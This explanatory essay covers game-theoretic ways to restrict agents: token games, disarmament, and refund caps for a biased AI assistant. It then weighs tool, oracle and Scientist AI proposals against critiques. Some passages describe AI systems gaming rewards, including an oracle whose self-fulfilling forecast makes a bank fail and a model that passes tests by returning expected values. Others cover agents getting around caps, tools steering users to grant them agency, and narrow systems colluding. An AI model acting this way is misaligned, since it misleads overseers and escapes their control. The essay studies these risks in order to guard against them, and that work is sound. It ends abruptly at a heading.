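Anyone can see whether a country sent an army, but not what its representative privately valued. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that checking those values requires a lot of insight into how the representative makes decisions, which is probably unattainable if a person makes the decision in their head. They therefore look for safe improvements that use only promises about visible behaviour.

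In one of their methods, a "token game", the players first promise to take particular real actions depending on what they write down. They then write down moves that have no effect in themselves and reveal them at the same moment.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over a newly ice-free seaway. Each country can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

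In the token game, each country writes "navy" or "announcement", and the agreement turns every default payoff v into 0.6v + 2 on average. Two announcements are now worth 3.2 each, and a lone navy still gets 5, but the other country gets 2 instead of 0. The countries can reach these averages because they have agreed to use actions that neither would choose by default. When one country claims the whole seaway with its navy and the other claims it by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. A lottery that gives the winner the better role two times out of three yields 5 and 2 on average. If both write "navy", the formula gives −4 each, which they can reach by tossing a coin between two navies and two announcements. (The paper's own table has −5.5, which doesn't fit its formula but is still better than −10.)

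If the countries use a public source of randomness, everyone can check afterwards that they did what the lottery required. But the guarantee holds only on average, and a country that loses the draw may have to accept −1 when it would have had 0 by default.

Software agents might have another option, because they can sometimes read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what their default versions would do. If the result would be wasteful, such as a fight, and both programs contain the same provision for renegotiating, they switch to an outcome better for both.

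### How often safe improvements exist

The Demand Game and the seaway dispute were designed to have a safe improvement. To see how common such games are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. They checked how often each of several methods could produce a safe improvement.

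| Method | Share of games with a safe improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Restricting representatives and changing what they value | 6.4% |
| Agreeing on a single fixed plan | 7.5% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players can also destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments between players | 46.3% |

The method from the Demand Game rarely works because it needs a spare set of actions that the players would otherwise avoid, and that set must reproduce the original game with payoffs at least as good in every cell. Such sets are rare in random games but may be more common in real conflicts, since people can often settle a dispute in a less harmful way than fighting.

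Payments make a large difference, but they make the method less like restriction and more like an ordinary contract. They also spread the benefits less evenly. In 33% of all games, a token game with payments could make only one of the two players better off.

The players must also agree on which improvement to adopt. When the Demand Game's method worked, both players preferred the same improvement about 97% of the time. Token games with payments find an improvement most often, but they also lead to the most disagreement. When they could benefit both players, the players disagreed about which one was best in nearly two thirds of cases.

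### Giving up actions in turn

Players could also promise not to use certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. They consider promises that take effect only if the other side makes a matching one. Each of the two drivers could promise to avoid route b if the other promised the same, so neither would risk being the only one to give it up. They would still have to avoid choosing the same route.

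*Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that checking whether a proposed disarmament is safe is as hard as checking whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, a problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. This is true even if one player gives up one action and the other gives up none.

In Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games, players instead take turns restricting their own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player wants to go first if the only choice is to give up defection entirely. But suppose players can also limit how often they may defect. With the payoffs from the previous section, a player who defects a fraction x of the time against one who defects a fraction y of the time gets 3 + x − 3y on average. A player who lowers their own limit by 10 percentage points therefore loses 0.1, while the other player gains 0.3.

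The players can therefore lower their limits in small steps. Say the first player cuts her limit by 19 percentage points, and each cut after that is nine tenths the size of the one before. If either player skips a turn, the cuts stop for good. Her first cut lowers her payoff by 0.19, but his reply of 17.1 points raises it by 0.51, so she gains by starting. He gains by replying for the same reason. If they continue, her limit approaches zero and his approaches 10%. Their payoffs rise from 1 each to about 2.7 for her and 3.1 for him. Deng and Conitzer proved that players who can restrict probabilities in this way can get close to any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee alone.

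The scheme fails if the players know which cut will be the last. The player due to make that cut would get nothing in return, so he wouldn't make it. The other player would foresee this and skip the cut before it, and so on back to the first. Limits on probabilities are also hard to check, because a single defection doesn't show that a player has exceeded a 10% limit. The players would have to let a public lottery decide when they may defect.

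### Who enforces the ban, and who stays outside it

Oesterle's model assumes that an agent takes a forbidden action with probability zero. A platform operator can come close to this for actions that pass through its own software, such as orders above a certain size. But Oesterle warns that agents typically adapt to get around whatever the governing system does. For example, a selling agent with a cap on its output might open a second account.

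If nobody can block the forbidden action, someone has to punish it. In the Cournot game, a firm that ignores the cap while its rival obeys will make 40.5 units and earn 1,640.25, which is 182.25 more than it would earn by obeying. To deter this, a fine has to exceed 182.25, or twice that if the regulator catches only half of all violations. Whoever imposes the fine also needs authority over both firms. A competition authority would be poorly suited to this, since protecting buyers would normally mean preventing such a cap.

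If one agent does not follow the ban, the others can end up worse off than if there had been no ban. A firm that keeps to the cap while its rival makes 40.5 units earns 1,093.50, compared with 1,296 with no cap. A driver who avoids route b while the other uses it gets 0 instead of 1. A country that disarms alone gets −5.

In larger groups, a restriction can sometimes still work when a few agents ignore it. One driver who takes a closed shortcut hardly slows down thousands of others, so the closure still helps most of them. But every driver is tempted to take it, and the benefit disappears if enough of them do. In the Demand Game, by contrast, a single armed country is enough to ruin the agreement.

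Conditional promises protect those who join, because they bind no one until everyone has joined. They also give each party a veto. If each AI developer promised to limit its systems only if all its competitors did the same, a single refusal would leave every system unrestricted.

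## The case for limiting a delegate whose aims differ from the principal's

A restriction can also help a principal when no other player reacts to it, if her agent's goal differs from hers. In 1977 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed a principal who hands a decision to an agent that knows more than she does but has a different aim. She can't pay the agent for good decisions or punish it for bad ones, so she can only choose which actions to permit. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes her trade-off: the agent needs discretion to use what it knows, but it can use the same discretion to pursue its own aim.

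Suppose the email assistant can now issue refunds. It reads each complaint and the order history, so it can determine what share of the price the customer is due, but its owner doesn't know that share. She wants to pay exactly what is due, but training has given the assistant the goal of pleasing customers, so it aims to pay more.

The owner could ask the assistant to report what each customer is due and then pay refunds according to a fixed rule. But the assistant would report whatever figure produced the refund it preferred, so in effect it would be choosing from the refunds the rule can produce. Ball and Gao note that committing to such a rule is equivalent to offering the agent a set of permitted actions.

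### Deriving the best cap

The customer is due a share s, which we assume is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the assistant pays a refund of a, the owner loses (a − s)², and the assistant, judged by its own goal, loses (a − s − b)². The assistant's bias, b, is how much more than the right amount it aims to pay. Because errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples the loss.

Without limits, the assistant always pays s + b, so it loses nothing and the owner loses b². The owner can instead keep the decision to herself and pay every customer the same refund. Her best refund is 0.5, which gives her an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

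Now suppose she caps refunds at c. The assistant pays s + b if that is below the cap and c if it isn't, so the cap takes effect once s exceeds c − b. Averaged over all customers, the owner loses

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The first term comes from customers who receive less than the cap, whom the assistant overpays by b, and the second from customers who receive the cap. As c rises, the total changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², so it is lowest at c = 1 − b.

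When refunds are capped at 1 − b and the assistant pays the maximum, the owner can infer only that the customer was due between 1 − 2b and 1. Such customers are due 1 − b on average, so that is the best single refund for all of them. The owner doesn't need to set a minimum, because the assistant never chooses to pay too little. Holmström proved that the best set of permitted actions in this setting is a single range.

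If b is 0.25, the owner should cap refunds at 75% of the price. A customer who is due 20% still gets 45%. One who is due 60% gets 75% instead of 85%, and one who is due the full price gets only 75%.

| With a bias of 0.25 | Owner's average loss | Assistant's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any refund permitted | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Refunds capped at 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0417 |
| Fixed refund of 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

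(The two losses under the cap are equal only because b happens to be 0.25.)

The owner and the assistant both do better with the cap than with a fixed refund, but only the owner does better than when the assistant has full freedom. Full freedom is the relevant baseline because an owner who couldn't set a cap would lose less by letting the assistant decide than by fixing the refund.

With a larger bias, a cap can help the assistant too. If b is 0.4, the owner would lose 0.16 with an unrestricted assistant, so she would pay everyone 0.5 instead. With a cap of 0.6, she loses only 0.0747, which makes the assistant worth using. The assistant's own loss also falls, from 0.2433 to 0.1707. The same is true for any bias between about 0.29 and 0.5. Above 0.5, no cap makes delegation worthwhile.

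The assistant should have less discretion as the conflict of aims grows. Under the best cap, it pays its preferred refund to a share 1 − 2b of customers, which is 80% if b is 0.1 and 20% if b is 0.4. Raising the cap lets the assistant distinguish between more customers, but it overpays each of them by b, so discretion costs more when the bias is larger. Ball and Gao show that, well beyond the uniform example, the best cap falls if the agent's bias grows in every state.

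### When a single range is best

The owner could also ban refunds in the middle of the permitted range, such as those between 50% and 60%. An assistant that would have paid 53% would then pay 50%, and one that would have paid 57% would pay 60%. If all values of s are equally likely, these changes cancel out, so the assistant still overpays by b on average, and its refunds are less accurate.

A hole can help if it pushes many more refunds down than up, which requires the number of customers to fall sharply as s rises. In Ball and Gao's model with a constant bias b, a hole can't help the principal of an informed agent if the density of s never falls at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. That limit is about 4% per percentage point of s for a bias of 0.25, and about 10% for a bias of 0.1.

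A single range is therefore more likely to be best when the two sides' aims are close. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) reached the same conclusion for a broad class of problems and applied its analysis to regulating a monopolist with private information.

The pattern of the bias matters as well as its size. Suppose the assistant is timid instead of generous, and moves only a fifth as far from a 50% refund as it should. It pays 40% to customers due nothing and 60% to those due a full refund, and the owner loses 0.0533 on average. If she permits only refunds of 25% and 75%, the assistant picks 75% whenever the customer is due more than half, because that is closer to its preferred refund. Her average loss falls to 0.0208. Ball and Gao credit Melumad and Shibano with proving in 1991 that a set of just two actions is best when the bias depends strongly enough on the state.

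### Removing the safe option to make an agent investigate

The discussion so far has assumed that the assistant knows what each customer is due. Often an agent has to find this out, and it may not make the effort. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that a principal can then gain by removing a safe compromise from the agent's options, even if the two agree about which action is best in every situation.

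His numerical example can be applied to refunds. Three eighths of customers are due nothing, a quarter are due half the price, and three eighths are due all of it. The owner loses 4 points if a refund is wrong by half the price and 16 if it is wrong by the full price. The assistant aims to minimize the same losses plus a penalty of c points for investigating a complaint.

If the assistant doesn't investigate, its best choice is to give everyone half, for an average loss of 3. Investigating would reduce that loss to zero, so it investigates only if c is below 3. But the owner would also save 3 points, so an investigation is worth up to 6 points to the two of them together.

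Now suppose she bans half refunds. An assistant that doesn't investigate has to give every customer either no refund or a full one, and loses 7 points. One that investigates loses only 1, from the quarter of customers who are due half. Investigating now saves the assistant 6 points, so it investigates whenever c is below 6.

| Cost of investigating | Owner's loss, half refunds permitted | Owner's loss, half refunds banned |
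| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 3 and 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Above 6 | 3 | 7 |

The ban makes the assistant worse off in every row, as it must when an agent chooses well and nobody else reacts. In the middle row, the assistant's loss rises from 3 to 1 + c. The owner's gain exceeds this increase only if c is below 4. Szalay points out that both sides would then accept the ban if the owner compensated the assistant.

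Szalay uses this reasoning to explain why some judges are allowed only to convict or acquit. In his general model, the principal removes a band of actions around the one that an uninformed agent would choose, and keeps the extremes available. The ban is worthwhile only for a moderately motivated agent, because a highly motivated one investigates anyway and a barely motivated one hardly responds. The ban can also be small. In one of his calculations, the best ban covers about 4.5% of the range when all states are equally likely, and about 17% when 99% of the probability lies at the two extremes.

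A principal has reason to remove extreme actions when the agent's aims conflict with hers, and moderate actions when the agent is reluctant to investigate. Ball and Gao study an agent with both problems. If its bias is small, the principal should cap its actions and also rule out those near the one it would choose without information. But she should set the cap higher than she would for an agent that already knew the state, because an agent with little say over the decision has little reason to learn. Sometimes she should permit one action that both sides consider too high in every state, since the chance to use that action gives the agent more to gain from learning.

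They also find that a slightly biased agent can be better for the principal than an unbiased one. If the agent is unbiased, the principal can't ban its default action without also banning her own. With a small bias, the two defaults differ, so she can ban the agent's and keep hers. In their uniform example, though, the principal's ideal bias never exceeds about 0.045, while delegating to an informed agent is worthwhile up to a bias of 0.5.

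### Why removing options often fails to encourage learning

An agent benefits from information by acting on it, so removing actions can make information less useful. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks when changing a finite list of actions makes information more valuable, whatever the agent believes beforehand and whatever information is available. Removing actions can do this only if the removed actions were never useful, or if none of the remaining actions had been useful before. Any other removal makes at least some information less valuable.

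A small change to the refund example shows how. Suppose 40% of customers are due nothing, 25% are due half, and 35% are due everything. The assistant can run a fraud check that catches one in ten of the customers who are due nothing. If the owner permits half refunds, the assistant gives them by default. Each fraud it catches then saves 4 points, so the check is worth 0.16 points per complaint. If the owner bans half refunds, the assistant's best default is to refuse everyone, and the check is worthless because the assistant would have refused those customers anyway.

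Whitmeyer explains that this doesn't contradict Szalay, whose principal knows what the agent believes and how it learns, and can tailor the ban to both. (Szalay's agent also chooses from a continuous range of actions.) A principal without that knowledge takes a considerable risk. In the table above, the owner gains 2 points from the ban if she is right about the cost of investigating, but loses 4 if the cost is above 6.

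The principal may do better by adding an option. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, a doctor can put a cast on an injured hand or do nothing. Permitting surgery as well makes information at least as valuable as before, because the doctor would operate only if confident that the bone was broken and displaced. Adding gentle exercises instead doesn't have this effect, because the doctor could prescribe them whenever the diagnosis was unclear.

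Szalay's argument also depends on there being a compromise action that is safe but seldom exactly right. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers problems without one, where each state has a single correct action and every other action is worth nothing. The safest action is then the one most likely to be correct. Banning it would make the agent learn more, but the agent couldn't use it even after learning that it was right. The paper proves that in this setting the principal can never do better than to permit every action.

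The alternative is to choose a different agent. A principal who thinks one of two states is 70% likely does best with an agent who thinks it is about 60% likely. That agent is less certain and so investigates more, but still favors the same state. In this model, at least, restricting a poorly chosen agent can't achieve the same result.

An AI agent's counterpart to a half refund might be giving a noncommittal answer or passing the case to a person. A language model doesn't tire of investigating, but one whose training rewarded it for finishing in few steps may still avoid checking. Removing the safe option could make such a model check more. But if the information it needs isn't available, it will have to guess, and the principal will have removed the action she most wanted it to take.

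### What changes when the delegate is an AI agent

These models fit software better than people in one respect, because software can make the principal's commitment credible. The principal will often be tempted to interfere. If the owner knows that the assistant's bias is 0.25 and sees it pay 60%, she can infer that the customer was due 35% and will want to correct the payment. But an assistant that predicted this correction would start from a higher figure. Szalay likewise restricts his argument to cases where the principal can't reconsider after the agent has investigated, as with a law that nobody can change for each trial. A payment system that automatically carries out every permitted refund comes close to meeting this condition.

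A principal who can't bind herself may still have reason to keep her word. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) study a principal who deals with a series of agents over a long period. They find that when the agent's bias is small, a threshold on the agent's decisions is best for almost all distributions of the state.

The assumption that the principal knows the agent's bias is harder to justify. Suppose the owner thinks b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. Her best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 0.65. This is lower than the 0.75 that would be best if she knew the bias was 0.25, the average, because the cost of overpaying grows with the square of the bias. Uncertainty about an agent's aims is therefore a reason for a tighter limit. If the owner doesn't know the direction of the bias either, she needs a floor as well as a cap.

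Researchers have begun working on ways to measure such differences. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model people who delegate to machines, and distinguish an agent's alignment with its principal from its capability. A self-driving car might take the motorway when its passenger would prefer a scenic route, either because its goal gives too little weight to scenery (poor alignment) or because it can't work out the best route (limited capability). Sourbut and colleagues show how to estimate alignment and capability from limited observations.

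Their alignment score measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, but not the direction of the difference. An assistant that overpays by 25 points and one that underpays by 25 could get the same score, though the owner would need a cap for the first and a floor for the second. She would also want to know whether the errors came from bias or a lack of skill, because better information might fix a lack of skill but not bias.

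The need for limits also depends on what the principal can check afterwards. Szalay notes that if the principal could verify the right action and pay a risk-neutral agent for accuracy, she could get the ideal outcome without restricting the agent. A developer who knows the right refund for enough past complaints can similarly train the assistant to pay the right amount, which reduces b itself. The case for a cap is strongest when nobody has the right answers to train on.

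A cap works only if the principal can rank the possible actions from low to high and enforce a limit on them. Refunds suit this well, because the payment system records every amount. But the assistant could still get around the cap by issuing two refunds on one order or adding a generous voucher, unless the system also counts those. The actions of an agent that can write code or operate a browser have no obvious ranking, so the principal has to judge a very large number of them separately.

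In Holmström's model, the principal also chooses the permitted set herself, but a company that buys an AI system inherits limits from its vendor. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". The company can narrow what the system recommends but can't undo the vendor's training. If a vendor had capped the refund assistant at 0.6, an owner who wanted a cap of 0.75 would lose 0.0484 on average instead of 0.0417.

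Park tested language models on 20 business scenarios, each with two defensible options, and compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. For a company using the model, such training has an effect similar to a restriction, though it isn't strictly one, because training that prevents harmful recommendations can also rule out useful ones.

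Finally, these models give the agent no way to change the permitted set. Under the best cap, the assistant loses 8b³/3 by its own goal, and it would lose nothing without the cap. Doubling its bias, b, therefore makes its gain from removing the cap eight times as large, so its incentive to remove the cap is strongest when the owner most needs it.

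## The case for AI that only answers or advises, and the case against it

A principal who can't judge thousands of possible actions one by one could instead limit an AI system to answering questions or giving advice. People who propose this usually have much more capable systems in mind, including some that could outthink whoever is in charge of them. They disagree about why the restriction would make such a system safe.

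### Tools, oracles and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the risks of advanced AI. A tool AI gives people information or plans and leaves all action to them. His main example, which opens the repost *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can ignore it.

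The essayist Gwern quotes Karnofsky at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent share their first step and differ in the second:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data.
2. If the software is a tool, summarise the calculation for a person. If it is an agent, take the action.

Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software, and wherever they can, they can choose the tool version of the second. He stressed that a tool is not an agent trapped in a box. Neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. He thought the tool design should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI means AI with general, human-like ability.

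Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were more cautious. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), they studied oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. Because a very intelligent oracle might have flawed goals, they analysed ways of controlling it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute put Karnofsky's proposal in the same category, describing tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

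An oracle with bad goals could still be useful if people can check its answers. Gwern credits Bostrom with observing that some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Anyone can check two claimed factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but nobody can check a plan for reforming a health service with a simple calculation.

K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes a less restrictive alternative to AI that only answers or advises. Drexler argued that people could get what they want from a superintelligent agent by using many separate AI services instead, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time. One service might design a machine part and another might test it. Developing new services would itself be a service, so even AI research could speed up without any single system that has long-term goals. A service can take actions,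 such as driving a car, but only as part of its task. Drexler accepted that people could still assemble agents from such services.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise accept that people might safely use narrow agents, such as one that only operates a drug-discovery laboratory, but they warn that narrow systems could collude with one another.

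### Scientist AI

The same 2025 paper proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. It starts from the claim that a dangerous agent needs three things:

- **Intelligence:** knowledge and the ability to reason with it.
- **Affordances:** the scope to change things in the world, which is roughly the size of the action space. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none.
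- **Goal-directedness:** a preference for some outcomes over others, and a drive to bring them about.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that removing any one of an AI's intelligence, affordances (its means of acting on the world) or goals would prevent most ways of losing control of it. If an AI lacks intelligence, people can outwit it. If it lacks affordances, it can't carry out a plan, and if it lacks goals, it has no reason to make one. They want to keep intelligence, so they restrict the other two. Restricting one would be enough in theory, but affordances and goals are both matters of degree, and either safeguard could fail.

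The paper's example of the difference between predicting and preferring is a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each label is to be right. Suppose a classifier has to predict whether an action will cause harm, and 30% of similar actions do. A standard training method penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it always answers q, its average penalty is

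−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.3, so the data alone determine the best answer. If the trainer counts harmful cases twice, the 0.3 in the formula becomes 0.6 and the best answer rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. That shift reflects a preference of the trainer's and nothing in the evidence.

Scientist AI can only report probabilities, and each question has just one correct probability given the system's data and starting assumptions. In principle, it therefore cannot choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have.

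Removing goal-directedness takes more work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main measures. The first changes the training data, because a language model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as the wish to survive. The new design would record most text as "this source wrote X", so that the system learns to explain why someone wrote X and, separately, to estimate whether X is true.

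The second measure, consequence invariance, changes the training process. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after people used its answers. It can still predict the effects of its answers, but training gives it no incentive to produce one effect over another.

Scientist AI could also restrict other agents. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of harm, and separate software would block the action if the risk was too high. In the 2026 design, this software compares the odds of harm with and without the proposed action. If sending an email would raise the chance of a data leak from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold, so software set to allow at most a fivefold rise would block it. *AI Safety* (2026) supports this use but recommends adding independent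 verification and operational controls.

If the design works, Scientist AI has no goals of its own by which the restriction could make it better or worse off.

### How strong the safety argument is

Training could still produce a system with hidden goals by accident. The central result of the 2026 paper limits that probability:

P(dangerous system) ≤ C × R.

If all the systems that training might start from are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous system is at most one in a million.

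R and C are hard to know. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has 40 steps, and the system must wrongly judge every one of them safe. If each error independently had a one in ten chance, the chance of all 40 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But if all 40 errors came from a single false belief that the system had a one in ten chance of holding, the plan would succeed one time in ten.

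The argument for a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training directly favours dangerous systems. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure C. The paper also leaves open whether the training data would contain enough information to recognise every hazard, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the system.

The design is also mostly unbuilt. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from donors. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of training text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero announced in July 2026 that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist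 AI will first be used to monitor other companies' systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the group is now researching agentic extensions. LawZero therefore assumes in its own plans that people will keep using agents.

### An answer is also an action

People act on the answers they get, so a system that only answers can still affect the world, even if it has no goal. Gwern illustrates this with Karnofsky's own example of a navigation app. When many drivers follow the same app, its routes change the traffic and can make everyone's journey slower, as a new shortcut can in Braess' paradox. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) mentions a legal team that submitted a court filing citing cases ChatGPT had invented.

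An oracle that does have a goal could use its answers to achieve it. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing, but if a trusted oracle publishes a forecast above 50%, depositors will panic and the chance will rise to 99%. A forecast of either 20% or 99% would be correct if published. But if developers reward the oracle for the accuracy of its past forecasts, it does better by publishing 99%, because the outcome is then nearly certain. Its average squared error is about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the lower forecast. So the oracle can earn more reward by publishing a correct forecast that causes the bank to fail.

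Scientist AI's developers have two replies. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence, which gives 20%. This works for the bank but less well for Google Maps, because drivers need to know what traffic will be like when other people follow the app too. The 2026 paper instead has the system estimate the chance of failure given each possible forecast. If more than one forecast would prove correct, separate software chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, though somebody still has to write good rules.

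Human review is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Gwern cites Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of a plan might leave out a drawback people would care about. Users also check a tool less carefully the more often it is right.

### The plan that turns a tool into an agent

Suppose the email assistant's owner asks it for the cheapest way to answer every complaint within an hour. The cheapest plan is probably to let the assistant send its own replies, rather than to hire night staff or set an alarm and do it herself. An assistant that only gives advice would then, if it answered honestly, recommend that she turn it into an agent.

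Armstrong makes this argument in general form in *Tools want to become agents*. The best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the available resources, and the AI is one of them. The more capable the AI is, the better a plan that lets it act will be. The AI's role may not be explicit in the plan, which might produce an agent as a side effect or get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

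One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent would keep acting. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. When someone asked whether anyone understood such hypothetical systems well enough to discuss how they might fail, Armstrong said that he could easily construct a toy case where his argument holds, but that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer. A reader then suggested that future tools might well develop gradually from earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong answered only that he had been working on the subject and that the work wasn't ready yet.

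The argument shows that a plan to give the tool more access may rank first. It does not support Armstrong's claim that a tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent. A tool that only ranks plans has no such motive, and its user can reject the plan. She can also exclude every plan that gives the tool more access, although she might not notice one that does so indirectly.

Users are a more immediate problem, because they can deliberately turn a tool into an agent. The 2025 paper on Scientist AI describes a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and reports back what happened. Karnofsky's point that choosing an action and carrying it out are separable steps counts against his case here, because users can also join them. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI refuse dangerous requests,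 but they say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

### What boxing costs

A principal who isn't sure that an AI has no goals can isolate it in a "box". Bengio and colleagues say earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that had already been built. They want to train the AI inside the box instead, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

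Limiting what an AI can output restricts its useful influence along with its harmful influence. An AI allowed only ten yes-or-no answers can send 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different messages, so it can steer its users toward at most 1,024 courses of action. That is enough to pick the best of 1,000 drug candidates that chemists have already listed, but far too little to explain how to make a new drug. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 24,000 yes-or-no answers and has far more room for a misleading argument.

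Restricting an AI to answers or advice also limits how much it can speed up work if a person has to check everything it produces. Suppose a business owner takes ten minutes to answer a complaint, eight to write the reply and two to check it. An assistant that writes instantly but can't send makes her five times as fast. Improving the assistant can't make her any faster unless she spends less time checking. In general, if checking takes a fraction f of the original time, the work can speed up by a factor of at most 1/f. Gwern applies this rule to high-frequency trading, where a firm can at most double its speed if its human overseers cause half the delay.

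Human checks can make results worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with computer assistance. At first the people chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games. Chess is a special case, though, because the program is designed to win, which is also the player's goal. A business owner who checks an AI assistant's refunds may also be guarding against a difference between its aims and hers, and that reason for checking remains when the assistant becomes more skilled than she is.

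### Whether agents learn more than tools

Gwern mainly argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. He begins with a version of the argument that losing options never helps. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can do at least as well as any tool. This version depends on the same premises as the general argument, so it doesn't show that an agent whose aims differ from its principal's would be better for the principal than a tool.

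Gwern has more persuasive evidence that a system learns faster if it can choose what to observe. Suppose one of 1,000 successive versions of a program introduced a fault. A system that can choose which version to test starts in the middle, halves the range each time, and finds the fault in about ten tests. A system that sees results for versions picked at random will usually need hundreds. He gives similar examples from medical trials, which can stop early if researchers adapt them to the results so far.

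But many of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the system, such as choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which stored examples to learn from. An AI that can only answer questions can still do all of these, and it can tell a person which version to test next. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that good probability estimates are enough to design informative scientific experiments. They also expect Scientist AI to learn from examples it generates with its own model of the world, much as AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by practising on games generated from the rules. So Gwern's argument shows that a tool may learn more slowly when a person has to run each experiment, but not that it must be less intelligent.

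Tool AI faces a different problem if it is trained by reinforcement learning, a common way to teach a system to make good choices by rewarding it for the results. Bengio and colleagues think this is one of the main ways AI acquires unintended goals. The online essay *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. That is good evidence that training can reward behaviour nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence of a lasting goal. Still, a developer who trained a tool this way couldn't assume it was as free of goals as Google Maps.

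### Competition between developers

Gwern expects AI agents to outcompete AI tools even if the tools are just as intelligent. He argues that customers don't want good advice about a route if a car could drive them there. A developer that limits its AI to giving advice may therefore lose customers to one that lets its AI act.

Suppose two developers share a market worth 10. They get 5 each if both keep their limits or both lift them. If only one lifts its limits, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each developer that lifts its limits also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and that risk lowers both developers' payoffs by an average of 2 each. The table gives one developer's payoff.

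| This developer | Other keeps its limits | Other lifts its limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its limits | 5 | 0 |
| Lifts its limits | 6 | 1 |

A developer raises its payoff by 1 by lifting the limits, whatever its competitor does, so both lift them and each ends up with 1 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had kept them. Even a developer that believes every argument for tool AI would do better for itself by selling agents.

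The result depends on how much of the risk each developer bears. Lifting the limits brings a developer 3 more from customers, so neither would do it if the added accident risk cost it more than 3. Liability could deter them in this way, and a common rule backed by an expected fine of more than 1 could also deter them.

The argument also depends on whether agents make the whole market more valuable. If the market were worth 20 when both developers sold agents, each would get 10 − 4 = 6, which is more than the 5 they get from selling tools. The developers would then face no dilemma, and the case for a rule would rest on harm to everyone else, which the table leaves out.

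Bengio and colleagues think global coordination is the only way out of this kind of competition. They hope Scientist AI would make agreement easier, because countries and companies would give up less if they could get many of the benefits of AI without agents.

### A limit on autonomous operation

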